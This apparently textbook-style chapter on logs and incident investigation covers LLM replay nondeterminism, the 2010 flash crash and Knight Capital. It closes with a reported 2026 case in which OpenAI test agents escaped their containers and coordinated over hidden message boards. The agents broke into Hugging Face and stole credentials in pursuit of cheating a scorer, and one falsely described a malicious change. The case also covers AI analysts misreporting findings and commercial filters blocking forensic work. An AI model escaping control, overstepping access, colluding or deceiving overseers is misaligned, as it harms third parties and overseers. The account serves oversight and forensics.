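An agent needs a longer manifest than a chatbot, because it can also use tools and act on what it reads. The manifest should cover at least five things:

| Item | What to keep | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version name and, if the operator has the model's files, their hashes | Whether the operator or supplier changed models |
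| System prompt | The full text | Which standing instructions applied |
| Tool definitions | Each tool's name, description and code | What a tool call actually did |
| Permissions | The accounts, directories and network addresses open to the agent | Whether the agent was allowed to act as it did |
| Retrieved documents | The text as the agent received it, with the time and source | Whether an instruction came from the operator or from something the agent read |

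Suppose the company in the overnight example gives the cleaning job to an agent. On Monday, the agent's "remove" tool moves files to a folder where staff can recover them. On Tuesday, a programmer changes the tool to delete files permanently but forgets to update its description. The agent makes the same calls for the same reasons on both nights, and its two transcripts look alike. The investigator needs both versions of the tool's code to see why Tuesday's files are gone.

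The operator has to keep the text of each retrieved document, not just its hash, because a web page may change after the agent reads it. This takes storage space and may mean keeping personal data for longer than the operator wants. Retrieved documents arrive while the agent is working, so in the replay formula they are among the inputs c₁ to cₙ, not part of the starting state S₀. The operator has to record them as they arrive, along with any change to the tools or permissions during the run.

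### Replaying a language model

Even with a complete manifest, an investigator may not be able to repeat what an AI model did. A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible token and chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always chooses the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

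*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested this on Qwen3-235B, a model whose files are public. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and limited each answer to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. If an investigator had repeated one of these runs under the same conditions, the chance of an exact match would have been less than 8 percent.

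All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The difference is trivial in a short biography, but an agent may be choosing between two commands at that point, and every later step depends on which one it chooses.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can determine which one gets the higher probability.

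Thinking Machines Lab found that an AI server's answers to the same request vary mainly because the number of other users varies. The server groups requests into batches to save time, and it may divide up the additions differently for a large batch than for a small one. No user can see or record how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed the server's processors, which perform thousands of calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, but the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave identical results every time.

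The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition was the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slowed the server, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a separate test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent for a later version in SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang also lets users fix the seed, the number used to generate random choices, so that a run can be repeated even at temperatures above zero.

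The replay still has to use matching equipment, because changing the number or type of processors can change a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worse for models that write out long chains of reasoning, because a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different argument. An operator who wants exact replay therefore has to add the processors, server software, temperature and seed to the manifest.

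Even without exact replay, an investigator can reproduce the damage by running the agent's recorded commands on a copy of the original files, if the transcript contains every command the agent issued. This treats the model's choices as recorded inputs, like the random numbers a logger saves. However, it cannot show whether the agent would have chosen differently with another prompt.

To find out whether the new prompt made the mistake more likely, the investigator has to run the model many times with each prompt and compare the results. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong directory in 60 of 200 runs with Tuesday's new prompt and in two of 200 with Monday's. That would be strong evidence that the new prompt made the mistake more likely, although the agent might have made it on Tuesday night even with Monday's prompt.

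### What a customer can check

Many companies send requests to a model on a supplier's servers instead of running one themselves. Such a customer can save its own prompts, tool definitions, permissions and documents, along with every answer it receives. It cannot hash the model, because the supplier keeps the files, so it can identify the model only by the name the supplier gives it. It also cannot see batch sizes or any instructions the supplier adds.

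If the same request produces a different answer a week later, the customer cannot tell whether the supplier has changed the model or the server was busier. The customer can send the same test questions every day and watch for changes in how often each answer appears. In the Feynman test, a customer who asked 100 times would expect "New York City" about once. Getting it ten times would suggest that something had changed, though the cause could still be a different pattern of load. The test would also miss a change that affects only subjects the customer did not ask about.

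A customer that uses a model with public files can store the files, check their hashes and run them on its own machines with the fixed order of addition. For a private model, the supplier could publish a hash of the files and later let an auditor check the files against it. The auditor could then confirm that the supplier had not altered the files, but would need further evidence that they had produced a particular answer.

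## Automated trading: the flash crash of 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012

US law requires brokers and exchanges to keep detailed records of orders and trades, most of which computers now handle faster than anyone can follow. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes, and regulators took almost five months to publish their full account. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital began sending millions of unwanted orders because of old code on one server. Its computers had been e-mailing staff about the fault since 8:01 that morning, but the firm still lost more than $460 million.

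### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss, closing 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the cause and published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 30 September. The SEC oversees trading in shares and in options, which are rights to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. The CFTC oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date.

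The report focused on the E-Mini, a future whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A large investor, unnamed in the report, wanted to protect itself against a fall in share prices by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. It gave the whole order to a selling program instead of having traders manage it. According to the CFTC chairman's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, the program aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes.

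A program that sets its selling rate by volume alone sells faster as the market gets busier. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If alarmed investors and other programs then raise the volume to 60,000, it sells 5,400 at whatever price it can get.

In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts, and other investors reducing their holdings sold another 45,000. The price fell about 3 percent in the four minutes from 2:41 through 2:44 p.m. The fall ended after the exchange's computers automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers had also become scarce for many individual shares, so the report described two crises of liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price much).

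### Why the account took 147 days

The regulators' staffs released preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (*Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, 2010). The full report took 147 days, more than 10,000 times as long as the selling program had run. An advisory committee issued recommendations in February 2011 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

The futures trading was easier to reconstruct than the share trading because E-Minis traded on a single exchange, whose log linked each trade to an account. Andrei Kirilenko of the CFTC and his co-authors used this log to sort more than 15,000 accounts into six groups, including small traders and high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on their study, counts 1,030,204 trades by 15,422 traders that day in the main E-Mini contract, more than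 twice the daily number of trades on the three days before. The study classed only 16 of the traders as high-frequency.

Share trades were harder to trace because many exchanges and private venues traded the same shares, and in 2010 no single log covered them all. FINRA, the brokers' own regulatory body, had an audit log for shares listed on Nasdaq. The exchanges owned by the New York Stock Exchange kept their own logs, and a group of options exchanges had another.

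Combining such logs was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Staff had to convert them to a single format, then match the entries for each order across several logs. Unless the logs shared a precise enough field, such as an order number, staff had to link the entries by hand or leave them unlinked.

The SEC could ask brokers to identify their customers through a system known as blue sheets, but blue sheets list only completed trades. An investigator studying a crash also needs the orders that traders changed or cancelled, because a price can collapse when buyers withdraw their orders, even if few people are selling.

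Clock errors cause further trouble when investigators combine logs. If two firms' clocks can each be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds in either direction, their timestamps can reverse the sequence of two events less than 100 milliseconds apart. This would rarely matter if people were typing the orders, but a trading program can react to another firm's trade within a few milliseconds, and an investigator could mistake the reaction for the cause. Synchronizing the clocks more closely shortens this interval but doesn't eliminate it, so investigators need other evidence for events that fall within it. For example, if an exchange's confirmation repeats a broker's order number, the order must have come first, even if its timestamp is later.

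### The dispute about the cause

CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, rejected the conclusion that the sale of 75,000 contracts had caused the crash. In a response quoted in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), it pointed out that the contracts made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume during the sale. The investor was hedging part of a $75 billion portfolio, as investors often do when conditions worsen.

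Waddell & Reed, the asset manager widely reported to be the seller, had already made a similar case in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The firm said that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily, and that the E-Mini had rallied during its trade, which suggested that the trade was not driving the price.

The 9 percent figure is weak evidence for CME Group's view, because the program's setting would have kept its share at about that level however much harm it did. The recovery is stronger evidence. If the program sold 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, it must have sold the other 40,000 in the last seven or so, when the price was recovering. That is about twice as fast as it sold during the fall, so its selling alone cannot explain how the price moved. Still, the same sale can push the price down much further when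 buyers are scarce than after they have returned.

Kirilenko and his co-authors concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but worsened the price swings by how they responded to unusually heavy selling.

An investigator can use the exchange's log to find out who sold, at what price and in what order, but not to settle this dispute. Whether the market would have crashed without the large sale depends on what thousands of other traders would have done, and the log does not contain the rules they used to decide. In the replay formula, removing the sale would also change many later inputs, because traders respond to one another.

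### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In July 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to replace the scattered logs with a single record of orders and trades in US shares and options, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and they declared the system complete in July 2024.

Each broker and exchange that handles an order reports every step, such as creating, sending, receiving, changing, cancelling or executing it. Both the sender and the receiver report a transfer, so a missing report from one can be detected from the other's.

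The central system links the reports in what the plan calls a daisy chain. Suppose a customer's broker records an order as A17 and sends it to a second broker. The second broker records it as B52 and sends it to an exchange, which records it as X90. The reports of the first transfer connect A17 with B52, and those of the second connect B52 with X90. The system can then give all the reports one CAT number, so an investigator can follow the order from the customer to the trade with a single search.

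The system works to the following timetable, in which every deadline is 8 a.m.:

| Days after the trade | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | Firms report their events |
| 2 | Regulators can read the raw data |
| 3 | Firms correct errors in their reports |
| 6 | Regulators can read the corrected and linked data |

If the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) had existed in 2010, investigators would have had linked records of the share trading about a week after the crash, too late to help stop it. They would also have needed the futures exchange's log, because CAT does not cover futures such as the E-Mini.

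The plan's estimate was 58 billion records a day. By 2024, CAT was receiving 154 trillion events a year, or about 611 billion per trading day. Reading one day's events at thirty seconds each would take 212 million people working around the clock. One reason for the volume is the growth in options quotes, the prices at which dealers offer to trade. According to the SEC, the median daily number of quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

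### Who pays for CAT, and whom it identifies

In 2016 the SEC estimated that CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief", as InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* reported. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate. The SEC made some of the savings possible by relaxing the deadlines for linking orders and the requirements for reprocessing late reports, and by letting the operator move older raw data to cheaper storage.

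The original plan also required CAT to hold customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* called the system one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in the financial sector. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce defending people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing".

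The SEC removed these details in stages, starting in 2020. In January 2026 it ended the last requirements to collect them and allowed the exchanges and FINRA to delete what the system already held. Investigators therefore have to ask brokers for customers' names, as they did in 2010. But CAT still gives each customer a code, so investigators can now follow one person's orders across several brokers before asking who that person is.

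CAT's funding has been in doubt since 25 July 2025, when a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 decision on how to share the costs. The ruling left the system in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court held that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, and had not accounted for CAT's actual costs in its economic analysis. The company that operates CAT for the exchanges warned that it might not be able to continue without a way to raise money.

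The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) set up a temporary funding arrangement for CAT in March. The buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA each pay a third of the cost assigned to a trade, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. CAT may not bill brokers after 31 March 2028. Opponents challenged the arrangement in the same appeals court within days. A separate lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require CAT at all.

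On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of CAT and paying for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as before. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, had argued for this in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The proposal would also keep the existing rules on synchronizing clocks and apply some of them to exchanges for the first time, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The public has 60 days from official publication to comment.

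### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Three weeks after the SEC ordered the creation of CAT, Knight Capital suffered a failure that regulators could not have stopped in time using any log. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and divided them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues.

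The SEC set out what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The fault developed over nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg.
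3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete the old code at the same time.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

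On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades, about 1,480 a second and nearly 19,000 for each parent order.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion more of 80 companies' shares than it had sold, and sold about $3.15 billion more of 74 others than it had bought. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

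Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The old version of the software was the dangerous one here, although undoing an update is often sensible when trouble follows it. Comparing the manifests of all eight servers would have shown the staff which one differed.

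### What Knight could have learned from its records

Several useful records existed before or during the failure, but none of them led anyone to stop the orders in time.

| Record | Did it exist? | Who received it? | What would it have taken to act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison of the code on the eight servers | No | Nobody | A second technician or a program checking the installation |
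| 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Yes, from about 8:01 a.m. | A group of Knight's staff | Someone with the job of reading them and the knowledge to recognize the old feature |
| A record that the parent orders were complete | Yes, in another part of the order system | That system, but not SMARS | A connection that made SMARS stop |
| The shares building up in an internal account | Yes, although the figures were late and inaccurate | Senior staff watching a monitor | Knowledge of the account's limit and authority to disconnect SMARS |

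The e-mails gave Knight its best chance to prevent the failure, because the first arrived 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30. Earlier orders, separate from the 212, had triggered these e-mails. Reading all 97 at thirty seconds each would have taken about 49 minutes, so the number of messages was not the obstacle. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. A hurried reader might also have found the wording reassuring, since Power Peg was supposed to be disabled. The SEC thought including the messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the failure.

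After the market opened, the monitor could do little to limit the damage. Senior staff saw a large volume of shares arriving in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an order. But the account also held trades from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new shares had come from. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitor did not display it and sent no automatic warnings.

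Knight's purchases and sales left it with unwanted positions totalling $6.65 billion. If these positions grew steadily, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed the $2 million limit within the first second. Disconnecting SMARS after five minutes, which would be quick for a person investigating an unfamiliar fault, would still have left Knight with about $740 million in unwanted positions.

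### Limits checked before an order leaves

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, was already in force and might have stopped Knight's orders. It requires brokers to have controls that block certain orders before they reach the market, including those that would exceed a preset limit on the firm's capital or a customer's credit, and those whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

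For a program like SMARS, the simplest check compares the child orders with the parent order. Let q be the number of shares in the parent order, e the number already traded, u the number in child orders still waiting at exchanges, and c the number in the next child order. The check lets the next order through only if:

e + u + c ≤ q

Suppose a customer wants 500 shares, of which 300 have traded and 100 are waiting. Another child order for 100 shares passes the check, because it brings the total to 500. A further order for 100 before either waiting order trades would bring the total to 600, so the check blocks it. A check that left out the waiting shares, u, would count only the 300 traded shares and let the extra order through. Power Peg had no working counter, so another program would have had to do this calculation.

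A second check protects the firm as a whole. Let P be the total value of its positions, U the value of its orders waiting at exchanges, v the value of the next order, and L the firm's limit. The order leaves only if:

P + U + v ≤ L

This version treats every order as adding to the risk. A real system also has to identify orders that reduce it, or a firm that reached its limit could never sell what it had bought. Knight had limits for some groups of traders, but they did not count waiting orders, and it had no firm-wide limit that could automatically block an order. With a working $2 million limit, Knight would have lost about $140,000 if it had lost the same proportion of its positions as it did on 1 August.

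Where orders are checked matters as much as the limit applied to them. Knight checked orders at several points before they reached SMARS, but the fault was in SMARS itself, so the extra orders it created never passed through those checks. The last check has to come after any program that can create an order. Ideally it should also run separately from that program, as the Therac-20's protective circuits worked separately from its faulty software.

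Choosing the limit is difficult because a low one blocks genuine business and a high one allows larger losses. Such limits would also have done little about the E-Mini sale in 2010, because the investor wanted to sell 75,000 contracts and every order would have passed the first check. A price limit, such as one that paused the program after a 2 percent fall, would have been more useful, although the investor would then have kept the risk it was trying to shed. Even if every firm stays within its own limits, their combined selling can overwhelm the buyers. Exchanges therefore need their own limits, such as the automatic pause in E-Mini trading.

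Logs help a firm choose these limits and keep them working. The firm can run past orders through a proposed check and count how many genuine orders the check would have blocked. It can also send a deliberately excessive order to a test copy of the system and confirm that the log records a refusal. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

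The log of refused orders can serve as an alarm during a failure. At Knight, an entry showing that SMARS had tried to buy more shares than a customer ordered would have been much easier to understand than "Power Peg disabled". The check would already have blocked the order, so staff could have looked for the cause without losing about $10 million a minute.

They would still have needed the records to find that cause before switching SMARS back on, and to check whether other systems had the same weakness. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk had mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a step to a checklist, but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

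## The logs of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Unlike Knight Capital's staff, who never read the e-mails that could have warned them, OpenAI's staff read and investigated several warnings about a group of AI agents in the summer of 2026, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face's computers. Three groups of investigators later reconstructed the attack from a very large set of records, and all three used AI models to help read them.

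### How the agents got out

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use it to obtain a secret text, the flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own container, a closed-off environment without direct internet access. The agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not lead to the flag, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

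From 8 July, agents used Artifactory to reach the internet and to leave one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers reveal its secrets, and by the afternoon they were running commands on the company's servers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

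The agents copied source code and credentials. According to a Hugging Face summary quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

### Warnings from May to July

The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes signals going back to the spring:

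| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and a message board in Artifactory, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had failed under the agents' traffic, and staff found signs of an administrator-level break-in | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials and built a replacement; tests resumed on 7 July |
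| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that unidentified AI agents had broken in | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detected unusual requests from Artifactory accounts | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, established the connection and blocked the test |

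The detection delay ended on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, because the staff on call then knew what the agents were doing. They could have stopped the test but did not think it was dangerous enough to do so. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The company's staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of its existence and significance on 5 July. Staff restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do and closed the route by which agents had gained administrator powers. Agents reached the internet again at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July and set up a new message board that afternoon, using a different feature of the same software.

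The delay on 19 July was shorter. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents in OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's monitoring tool.

### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The agents had run much of the attack from somebody else's rented cloud computer, which they had taken over. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that computer and matched them with logs from its own servers. It recovered 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its animated replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*.

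This number is a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs. The agents also had administrator access to the rented computer and could have changed the logs before anyone copied them. Comparing the entries with logs from Hugging Face's own servers was therefore an important check, but it could not confirm actions that never touched those servers.

noze's summary of the timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The last recorded action came almost 58 hours after an agent first read a file from one of Hugging Face's servers. Several of the company's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody raised the warnings' priority or combined them in time.

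Some of the log was unreadable at first because the agents had split up and encrypted much of the data they sent. A simple search found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that staff found after working out the encryption key. A company that had stopped at the simple search would have left the rest unchanged, with no sign that it had missed any.

Hugging Face used AI models to read the log, which took hours instead of the usual days, according to its first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that these were Anthropic's models. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the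 stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The company advised others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

### Two companies, one incident

For four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it and OpenAI each had records the other needed. At the time of the announcement, Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible or which model they used. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that the agents had entered Hugging Face.

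OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials on 20 July and made a routine request for Hugging Face to cancel them, which brought the two investigations together. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because the attacker had used them. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where the agents kept files.

OpenAI built its own reconstruction from the agents' transcripts, its security alerts, the storage of the first Artifactory server and files from the outside account. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. The reconstruction includes a list of events from 20 April to 20 July, most timed to the minute.

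OpenAI also searched millions of older runs. It found that agents had increasingly shared data with one another through unintended channels during one training run behind the model mainly responsible for the attack. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI measured the trend only after the attack, although the evidence was already in the logs.

The reconstructions agree closely on some events. Wijk and colleagues put the first reading of a file on a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI put it at 04:38. They put the first command on those servers at about 16:00 and 16:07, respectively.

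In both reports, an agent found Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, but Wijk and colleagues count two working credentials and OpenAI counts fourteen. The accounts also differ on when agents began running commands on the rented computer. In noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, agents were running commands there with full administrator powers from 04:01 on 9 July. In OpenAI's list, they first ran code there at 08:30, and the first confirmation of administrator powers is at 11:34. OpenAI may not have had a record of the earlier commands, or the two companies may have counted different things. An investigator with only one of these accounts would have had no reason to doubt its times.

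### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models, sent staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to examine the agents' behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, joined them. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August and questioned nine of its researchers.

OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with a small remainder that the investigators did not fully sort. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, so they could follow a message from the agent that posted it to the agents that read it and see what each did next. OpenAI let the investigators use its GPT-5.6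 Sol model for the analysis for free, and they estimated that this use was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

The transcripts helped answer two questions that Hugging Face's log did not, the first of which was how many agents took part. Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", and a list of commands arriving from one rented computer would look much the same whether one agent or 700 had sent them. The message board showed hundreds of agents dividing up the work, with a few handing out assignments and others carrying them out.

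The agents searched Hugging Face mostly for clues about how an automated scorer worked, according to the reasoning Wijk and colleagues found in the agents' transcripts. Many agents had concluded that their tasks had no solution. They had also worked out how to calculate the flag without attacking the program, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. Hugging Face concluded instead that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, which is a reasonable inference from the datasets they took, and OpenAI's report gives the same explanation.

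The investigators read most of this reasoning in summaries written by another AI model, so they could be wrong about the motive, which matters for preventing similar attacks. If the agents wanted solutions, better protection for solution files would remove their reason to attack. But if they were trying to deceive a scorer, they might attack any system that seemed likely to contain information about it.

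OpenAI had never set up a scorer of that kind. The agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

### Printing and reading

At one line per action, a line printer that prints 1,000 lines a minute could print the 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's record in about 18 minutes. The printout would fill 294 sheets at sixty lines a sheet. If a person needed a minute to understand each line, reading it all would take about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks, while the attack lasted less than 108 hours.

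On 11 July, the busiest day of the attack, the agents averaged 320 actions an hour. If each action took a minute to review, six people could have kept up with that rate, and eighteen working eight-hour shifts could have covered the whole day. But Hugging Face did not have the agents' log that day. Its staff would have had to recognize the attack in the logged traffic of a large website, most of which was harmless.

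Reading the transcripts would have taken far longer. Suppose each of the 1,300 transcripts contained a million tokens. This is a low estimate, because many ran to several million. Assume also that a token is three quarters of a word, that a person reads 240 words a minute, and that a working year has 2,000 hours:

1. 1,300 × 1,000,000 = 1.3 billion tokens
2. 1.3 billion × 0.75 = 975 million words
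3. 975 million ÷ 240 ≈ 4.06 million minutes, or about 67,700 hours
4. 67,700 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 34 working years

OpenAI would have needed about 1,400 readers to finish reading in six eight-hour days. Each would have read less than one transcript, and somebody would still have had to work out how the transcripts were related. The 63,000 messages alone would have taken one person 525 hours at thirty seconds per message.

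On the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough for AI models to read 1.3 billion tokens once in just over three minutes. Interpreting the transcripts and checking the results took much longer. The models produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the three investigators could not check thoroughly either.

### Gaps in the records

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times and did not timestamp individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct the timestamps. Wijk and colleagues developed a way to estimate them and tested it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for twenty actions. Their graphs of the attack depend on these estimates.

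Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. Containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of the transcript, and an unknown number of transcripts ended too early. To measure the gaps, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the messages, but included only a little over 90 percent of the agents' actions on the board.

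The message board was also incomplete, because agents had exchanged some information elsewhere, for example through files on outside services. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator powers over the machines running Artifactory and could probably have edited old messages. Wijk and colleagues found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board significantly, but could not rule it out.

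At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspected that an outside process had ended the runs but could not identify it. The stoppage probably slowed the attack, and it came more than a day before Hugging Face shut the agents out.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the break-in at OpenAI that led to the alert of 19 July. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies.

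They could not rerun the agents to compare their behaviour under different prompts, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95 percent of them, which was a sensible way to contain it. OpenAI ran such a comparison itself but did not name the model it used. In preliminary results, agents attacked systems outside their task less than one percent as often when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. This suggests the bare setup of the test contributed to the attack, although it does not show what the deactivated model would have done.

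### Errors by the AI analysts

Wijk and colleagues wrote that the AI agents that did most of the reading were often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

In a third error, the analyst's summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change a false, innocent-sounding description. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it replied that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the change, in effect treating the attackers' approval of one another as permission.

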